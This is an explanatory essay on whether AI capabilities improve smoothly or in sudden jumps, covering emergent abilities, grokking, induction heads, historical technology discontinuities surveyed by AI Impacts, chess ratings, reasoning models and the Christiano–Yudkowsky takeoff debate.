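The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that mistakes are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Even the best model, an open one with 32 billion parameters, was getting fewer than half its totals right within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

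Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reacting to their own mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Here accuracy per step changed sharply because developers had changed how models work through a problem.

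### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much training compute.

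Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also saw a possible weakness in their evidence, because on six of the tasks small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this the main explanation. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the chance p of getting each one right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of completely correct answers, p^5, goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks, with digits in place of steps.

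Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The jump disappeared when they measured how far each answer was from the right one instead of counting perfect answers. It also disappeared when they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, because small models were occasionally right. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice was correct.

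Large gaps in size between models also make steady progress look more sudden. The GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, a gap equivalent to nearly two years of growth if training compute rises in proportion to size and doubles every five months. An ability that developed steadily over those two years would look like a sudden jump between two neighbouring points on a graph.

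Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is a fair point about usefulness, since a payroll program must get every digit right, but someone who had counted wrong digits could still have predicted the improvement. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, objected that some jumps remain even when the measure is continuous.

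*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) supports Tamkin's objection. The researchers trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same collection of text and compared their loss with their scores on 12 tests. Eight scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four, on exams and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold was the same for every model size that reached it, and on the exams it remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer.

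Du and colleagues also found a problem with the Brier score, one of the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen answer averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve smoothly as the model becomes less confident, even if it gets no better at picking the right answer.

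Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster who looked only at earlier scores would still have missed it. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer.

Luck also affects when an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. They learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing badly. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers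 used a continuous measure based on loss.

Developers usually train only one large model of each size. If the chance of success is 30% at one size and 70% at the next, a single run at each size has a 49% chance of producing a failure and then a success. The apparent threshold between the two sizes would then be partly due to chance.

Raising the share of relevant training data had a similar effect to using a larger model. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised part of it 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all scored around chance or better. Gradually increasing the share of exam questions made an abrupt improvement more likely, although most of that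 improvement came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a direct test: scoring the same models with both a strict and a continuous measure. If only the strict score jumps, the scoring rule is responsible, but if both jump, something in the models has changed.

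### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI found that a network could memorise its training examples and then, long afterwards, learn the rule behind them. They trained a small Transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock. In this arithmetic 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 and 100 − 97 = 3. The network saw half of the possible divisions and had to fill in the rest.

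A neural network trained on division problems answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On problems it had not seen, it barely improved until step 100,000 and became almost perfect only near step one million. The researchers named this delayed success grokking. The rise happened somewhere in the last nine-tenths of the run, but it looks more sudden than it was on their chart, which has a logarithmic axis.

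The amount of data strongly affected the delay. On a related task, when the network was trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percent of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the network improved on seen and unseen examples at roughly the same time. The optimiser's settings also mattered. Weight decay, AdamW's gradual shrinking of the weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes, and the learning rate had to be within a factor of ten of the right value.

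*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that had learned to add in this wrap-around arithmetic. The networks added numbers by rotating around a circle, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. The mechanism for this developed gradually while the score on unseen examples stayed poor. The score rose only once the mechanism was strong and training had removed the memorised answers. Even this jump therefore followed gradual changes inside the network, but the researchers could track them only because they had worked out what the network was doing.

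In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed the delay on arithmetic tasks and created it on images, language and molecules. They linked it to the overall size of the weights. This makes grokking look more like a result of particular training conditions than a general law. Large language models also see most of their text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. However, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay for five kinds of grammatical rule. Models handled phrases from their recent training text correctly before they could apply the same rule to other phrases.

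### Induction heads

Language models abruptly acquire one widely useful skill, which is guessing the next word from what followed the current word earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs" appears again later, "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the mechanism behind such guesses in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Transformers contain attention heads, which pass information from selected earlier tokens to the current one. The guess takes two of these heads, and either is of little use for it without the other. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses those marks to find the earlier "Mrs" and copies what followed.

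Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training. In every language model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. In the same period, the models acquired most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text, a change large enough to make a visible bump in the overall loss. When the researchers altered the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

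Later experiments showed how unpredictable the timing can be. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined public models of five sizes, with each size trained ten times from different starting weights, to find when each model learned tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the small models never did. The larger ones learned sooner on average, but at widely varying times. The probability of the right answer typically rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

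Baherwani and colleagues then transplanted attention patterns from the copy saved just after a jump into the one saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that the model already had every part of the skill except the right pattern of attention. We would not expect this result if the jump came from a change of scoring rule or from compounding over steps.

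How hard such a pattern is to learn depends on the data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified model, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

A skill that appears suddenly during training may not appear suddenly to people outside the laboratory. In Baherwani and colleagues' study, the saved copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps. That interval would last about ten hours in a 60-day training run. Users see only the finished model, so they notice a jump only if one release finished training without the skill and the next has it.

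### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

If skills appear abruptly, the smooth fall in overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. A model learns a piece once it has seen enough examples of it, so it learns common pieces first. If the frequencies of the pieces follow a power law, the total loss does too, as in the earlier toy model of rare patterns in language.

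In that toy model, a learner that has mastered 100 patterns lowers its remaining loss by about 0.4% when it masters the next one. Doubling the data lets it master 64 more patterns and lowers the loss by 18%. It masters each of those 64 abruptly, but nobody watching the total loss would notice any single one.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles to test the idea, with some puzzles far more common than others. Solving each one meant working out whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. As the researchers increased the training set from 10,000 examples to 5 million, networks went quickly from guessing to solving each puzzle, starting with the common ones, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

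Michaud and colleagues built this dataset to fit the theory, and ordinary text fits it less well. In public language models, some predictions improved at one model size, but most improved a little at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several pieces of knowledge at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes instead that networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel.

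If the theory is roughly right, a smooth loss curve is no evidence that particular abilities will develop smoothly. The total loss would jump visibly only if many predictions depended on one missing component, as they do with induction heads.

### AlexNet and overhangs

Sometimes the ingredients for an advance exist for years before anyone combines them. Forecasters call these unused ingredients an overhang. The usual example in machine learning is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the winner, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

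AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type of model already in use in 1989, but its designers had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two video-game graphics cards, which trained the network in about six days. If computing improved by 58% a year, machines at the same price would have needed two months for the same training in 2007 and more than a year and a half in 2002.

The training photographs take up about 140 gigabytes. Storing them would have cost $13 million in 1985 and about $4 in 2015. People had been putting photographs online for years, but a network could not learn categories from them until somebody labelled them.

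By AI Impacts' measure, the jump was smaller than its reputation. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and it then fell by 10.5:

(10.5 ÷ 2.4) − 1 ≈ 3.4 years

On a logarithmic scale, which suits error rates because they cannot go below zero, the result is about 4.9 years. Both results are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, although two contests are a very weak basis for a trend. The blogger srconstantin charted results from 2010 to 2016 on a logarithmic scale and also found roughly steady progress with a break in 2012. Speech recognition showed a similar break when neural networks arrived, but strategy games and most language tasks did not.

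An overhang differs from the other mechanisms because studying the old methods can't reveal what is coming. No analysis of the 2011 winner's errors, however fine the measure, would have predicted AlexNet. An overhang can be identified by running the new method on old inputs. If AlexNet worked nearly as well with the photographs and chips of 2005, that would mean only the method, or somebody's willingness to try it, had been missing. If it failed, that would mean the data or the chips had only recently become good enough. CPLEX 6.5, which drew on decades of unused theory, is a clearer case of a backlog of ideas.

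An overhang, or large unused stock, can produce a sudden result only if the other inputs are already sufficient to use it. AlexNet's designers could use their whole dataset at once, but developers of language models could not afford to train on all the web's text at once, so they drew on it gradually.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

When an ability is improving but is still too weak for a test to register, researchers can use a finer measure to detect it. A model that completes 0.5% of its 50-step tasks will probably fail its first 20 attempts, but it should succeed about once in 200. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an evaluation called PassUntil, which repeats a problem until the model solves it and so can measure very low success rates. Other researchers trained small models further on a particular task, which made the ability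 appear earlier, and used the shift to estimate when larger models would acquire it without the extra training.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast because the forecast has to cover the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions across five families of models. On one science test, the probability of the correct answer was closely related to training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the result was closely related to compute for only 40%. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30%, while that of one wrong answer rises from 10% to 40%. The model has improved by the first measure, but it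 now gets the question wrong.

General formulas that predict scores from loss have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of the cases they reviewed, and small changes in the set-up could change the trend completely. One reason is that the link between loss and ability depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same mix of text, even when their designs differ, but this link breaks when the mix changes.

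Forecasts improve when they use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. That is accurate enough for planning, but a low average error can hide a completely wrong forecast for the task that matters. If scores are at chance and the finer measures are also flat, as they were above Du and colleagues' threshold, past performance gives little indication of when the change will come. When luck decides whether a run succeeds, a forecast can at best give a probability of success.

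### What storage and optimisation could trigger

Cheaper storage and better optimisers can each contribute to a sudden result, but usually something else determines when it happens.

| Mechanism | Role of storage | Role of optimisation | Other ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | More training data slowly lowers errors | Slightly lowers errors for the same compute | A task that one mistake can ruin |
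| Scoring | Only through gradual improvement | Only through gradual improvement | A strict test |
| Skills learned abruptly | More examples of rare skills | Can change when a skill appears | A network able to represent the skill |
| Overhang | Builds up the unused stock | Could supply the missing method | Processors, labels or a new design |

Optimisers have only a small direct effect on long tasks. If developers used the 2.6-fold saving in compute from Adam and Muon with Hyperball to train a larger model on more data, the data would grow by a factor of 1.6 and the data term would shrink by about 13%. If the error per step shrank by the same proportion, an error of 10% would become 8.7%, and success on 50 steps would rise from 0.5% to 1%. Starting from an error of 1%, success would rise from 60% to 64%.

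Optimisation has more influence on abrupt learning, as the experiments with weight decay show, because training can end at a solution that memorises or one that generalises. For a convex model, a faster solver only reaches the same loss sooner, but that can be enough to meet a deadline. An airline that needs a new crew schedule every day cannot use a solver that takes 30 hours, but cutting the running time by 30%, to 21 hours, would make daily planning possible.

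## How often technologies and AI have jumped in the past

Some technologies have advanced in a single step by more than a century of progress at their earlier rate. Such jumps are rare, and many involved one feature, such as the size of a ship or the range of a gun. In the AI trends that AI Impacts examined, the largest jumps equalled only a few years of earlier progress.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

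AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a public bounty. Its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined.

For each data point, they took the average rate of progress between an earlier point and the one just before it, without fitting a line to all the data. They also reconsidered the trend's shape and starting year as they went. Such choices can change the result enormously. Before 1945, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The time needed to get there from 2 at the old rate depends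 on the assumed curve:

exponential growth: 1,000 × ln(4,500 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 5,600 years

straight line: 1,000 × (4,500 − 2) ÷ (2 − 0.5) ≈ 3 million years

AI Impacts' figure for nuclear weapons is about 7,000 years. They are a huge jump on any of these assumptions, but the steamship *Great Eastern* is a less clear case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had followed a curve closer to a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster towards a fixed date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

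### The ten large jumps and the other 53

Ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that also clearly broke an established trend.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
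| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
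| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts found 53 other events with smaller or less certain jumps. Five clearly broke a trend, but by only 10 to 100 years of progress. The other 48 stood out from trends too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. For example, two little-known cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each seem to be over a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because records of earlier machines are missing. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead.

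Many famous inventions caused no jump in the measures examined. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. The capacity of transatlantic cables and the energy of particle accelerators rose smoothly.

### What caused the jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains several of the jumps by thresholds. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped in one day, although aeroplanes had been getting faster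 gradually for sixteen years.

The physics of missiles makes the same effect stronger. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to coast to its target. If the Earth were flat and had no air, the slowest launch that could cover a given distance would have an average speed along the ground of

√(gravity × distance ÷ 2) = √(9.8 × 2,600,000 ÷ 2) ≈ 3,570 metres per second

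This is about 6,900 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, an airliner, had crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots in 1945. Any missile that could make the crossing was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone following the range of rockets could have predicted this, so the sudden jump in the record did not necessarily surprise engineers.

Other jumps came from new physics. Nuclear weapons release energy from the nuclei of atoms, which earlier explosives could not do, and they need a critical mass of material. They also followed a sharp rise in spending, as the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The superconductor of 1987 belonged to a family of ceramics that researchers had discovered the year before. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the jump it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

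Sometimes a builder pushed one feature to an extreme at the expense of others. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun could hit a city but not a much smaller target, and Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have delivered a text of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

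The same pattern appears across all 38 trends. The 16 that tracked a single feature of a product averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the others. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job had no hundred-year jumps. This matters for AI forecasts because a benchmark score may be closer to a measure of a single feature than to a measure of usefulness.

Jumps also tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue instead of returning to the old rate.

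### Why the survey gives no simple base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large, clear jump, but an ordinary technology is probably much less likely to have one, because the researchers were looking for jumps. Suppose 20 of 1,000 technologies have had a large jump. If people suggest half of those and 2% of the rest, the researchers will study 10 technologies that jumped and about 20 that didn't. They will find jumps in a third of their sample, although the true share is 2%. AI Impacts therefore describe their results as a loose upper limit.

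The study may also have undercounted jumps, because it covered only certain trends over short periods. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had first believed, because the team often found them without looking. However, the ten events are not fully independent, since four of them concern how fast a person, message or weapon could cross the Atlantic.

The estimated chance of a jump depends as much on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress as on which trends are sampled. A trend had on average about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or 2% over 20 years, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. A forecaster might start from 2% when estimating whether AI will jump before 2046, and from 14% when estimating whether a particular advance will come as part of a jump. The 14% figure seems more suitable when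 a field will make a lot of progress in a few years, though both figures come from a sample chosen for its jumps.

### Chess

AI Impacts' survey included two measures of AI: AlexNet's contest, where the jump was worth only a few years, and computer chess. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which the difference d between two players predicts the stronger one's average score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

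A lead of 50 points predicts a score of 57%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing thousands of games on standard computers. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the highest rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Part of this jump came from a change in the test. The association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained 120 points at the time, probably because of the new hardware. This equals 2.4 years of progress, since chess programs were gaining about 50 points a year. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) also uses the Swedish ratings, so it is not an independent check.

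Chess also shows how slowly a program can pass through the human range. Programs were playing at the level of weak human players by 1957, but the top program rating on the Swedish list did not pass the best human rating until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. A program overtakes a single opponent of fixed strength faster. If it gains 50 rating points a year, its expected score rises from 9% to 91% in 16 years. For the public, the change came in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

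*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that chess had a hardware overhang of about ten years, meaning that computers were powerful enough for much stronger play about a decade before programmers wrote the software to achieve it. But ratings never jumped by ten years' worth of progress, because programmers improved the software gradually.

### Five decades of AI research

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) covers more than chess. It compares several measures of output with the computing power and people available. The measures are counts of AI papers and patents, scores from chess and from standard language and image tests, and an index built from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. All of these grew roughly exponentially. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the whole period, while the index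 and the chess ratings, converted to an exponential scale, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

They explained the growth with a standard formula from economics:

output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A is a constant that stands for productivity. Doubling computing power alone raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. If computing power doubles every two years, its contribution to output doubles every ten, which matches the growth of papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent 0.2 from the American research industry, where about 80% of the value produced goes to pay employees, rather than choosing it to fit the AI data.

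The "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding fell and many projects failed, do not stand out in these results. This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because the series have only one data point per decade before 2000 and would not show a jump followed by a few slow years. An index of thousands of tests also averages out sudden gains on any one of them, and the number of papers measures how much researchers write, which may have little to do with what their programs can do.

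The formula also assumes that AI research uses a constant share of the world's computing power, but that share has probably grown. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Patents have also grown about as fast as the test scores since 2012. At one doubling every three years, a quantity grows eightfold in nine years, which would have taken 30 years at the old rate. A lasting increase in the growth rate can therefore put a trend 21 years ahead without any single large jump.

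### The arrival of reasoning models

A more recent change in speed came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for it with four measures:

- an index that combines many benchmarks
- the length of software task that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR
- an index of mathematics tests
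- WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They used each to predict the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalises a curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly.

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not prove a sharp break. More computing per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning also arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to say what caused the change.

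WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while developers had been training their models for different conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

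The break was probably far too small to count as a substantial discontinuity. Task length on METR's measure had been doubling about every seven months, so ten years of progress at once would be 17 doublings, a more than 130,000-fold increase. A model that could do ten-minute tasks would have to be followed immediately by one that could do tasks requiring more than ten years of full-time work. Smaller changes still matter in a field moving this fast. If progress is three times as fast, a capability that a regulator expected in three years arrives in one year.

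### The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, expects AI to improve fairly continuously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks a sudden leap is quite possible. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running response to Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then began a long written debate, a later part of which concerned a real result.

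That result came from EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it that November, Yudkowsky at first thought it might flatly contradict Christiano's view, because DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had used 200 million frames or more. An outside estimate then suggested that MuZero's most data-efficient version would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match it.

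Christiano replied that the two previous years had probably brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was ordinary. AI Impacts' measure supports this, putting EfficientZero only about four months ahead of the trend. The earlier gains average 2.83-fold a year, and at that rate a fourfold gain takes ln(4) ÷ ln(2.83), or 1.33 years, whereas this one took a year. DeepMind published similar work soon afterwards. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but the fourfold estimate was rough and nobody had tested it directly.

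Christiano's general argument is that competition makes sudden jumps less likely. If a technology is worth a lot of money, many people will work on it, and they will find most of the easy improvements before any one team can make a large jump. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, so observers can watch it catch up. He expects very powerful AI to come from a crowded field, with far more people and money than language models had in 2021. He said that major applications from clever insights in uncrowded fields would count against his view. In the comments, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, where a fast takeoff means that world output doubles within one year without first doubling over four.

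Yudkowsky argued that investors may not recognise the right line of work until very late. His main example is human evolution. For most of their history, human ancestors gained little visible advantage from their growing intelligence, and an investor who wanted fast runners would have invested in cheetahs. Once humans were intelligent enough to build on one another's inventions, they overtook every other species very quickly by evolutionary standards. He suggested that AI might similarly need several parts before it works well, and that a new method which looks like a 20% improvement could supply the last part.

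Christiano answered that evolution, unlike companies, cannot plan or copy a rival's design, and that it was not selecting for the ability to do science. He added that companies would pay for mediocre AI long before it became excellent. This is a good reply if the mediocre versions are useful, but it has less force if the key ability is worth almost nothing until it is nearly complete, as with an aeroplane that can fly only three-quarters of the way across an ocean.

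Yudkowsky also objected to judging the dispute by single events. Even if progress is jumpy, most weeks are quiet, so Christiano will usually seem right. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance of a big jump in a given year and another gives 10%, a quiet year favours the first by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or 1.09 to 1, while a jump favours the second by 5 to 1. One jump would cancel about 19 quiet years, so a few years of smooth progress cannot settle the question.

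Events since 2021 partly support each side. Language models, already a busy field, attracted enormous investment and became the leading form of AI, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But reasoning models then changed the slope of several trends, and a forecaster who had extended the earlier trends would have underestimated progress.

### Sorting and optimisation

In the discussion below the transcript, a commenter asked whether new algorithms were a counterexample to steady progress. Insertion sort, which places items in order one at a time, takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes far fewer steps for a long list.

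Sorting made no such leap in practice, since people did not spend decades using the slow method before somebody found a fast one. In the 1890 American census, clerks and electrical machines already used an efficient method called radix sort. John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down the slower insertion sort in the same year. The commenter largely accepted that performance is more continuous than ideas are, because turning an idea into a working program takes time and money.

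Christiano thought combinatorial optimisation, convex optimisation and graph algorithms had followed a similar course, in which a reasonably good method arrived early and improvement was slow after that. He guessed that about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from big jumps. He allowed exceptions, such as a method with a much better worst-case guarantee than one that already worked well in practice. Linear programming after 1979 fits this exception quite well.

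The history of CPLEX offers a rough check for mixed-integer programs. Version 6.5, which used the backlog of theory, made the solver at most ten times faster, out of a total gain of 29,530 times between 1991 and 2007. Its share on a logarithmic scale is therefore at most

ln(10) ÷ ln(29,530) ≈ 22%

That is up to twice Christiano's guess, but it still leaves most of the progress to ordinary releases.

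An invention can also be important without producing a visible jump. Christiano doubted that the Transformer would stand out on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky said something similar about an early method for training deep networks, but added that nobody could reproduce modern results without the advances of that period. Both points are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with computing power. The Transformer was the most valuable change in their study, but a forecaster who looked only for jumps in 2017 would have missed it.

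### Whether a smooth line can always be found

Critics of the continuous view object that it is too easy to defend afterwards, because someone can always choose a measure, period or group of researchers that makes progress look smooth. For example, Go ratings recorded inside DeepMind between 2014 and 2018 would probably have formed a smooth line, but the rest of the world saw a previously unknown program beat a champion.

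The definition of a crowded field can also be adjusted after the fact. A commenter on Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange pointed out that heavier-than-air flight was arguably uncrowded when the Wright brothers began, while flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. If a small team built very powerful AI with some new technique, a defender of Christiano's view could say that AI was crowded but the technique was not.

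It is best to choose the measure beforehand, because afterwards people can search for one that makes progress look smooth, or for one narrow enough to show a jump, such as the speed of a 140-character message. Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on future benchmarks, translation or robotics, and Epoch AI tested its curves on data it had not used to fit them. But Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed, and people can't bet on an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

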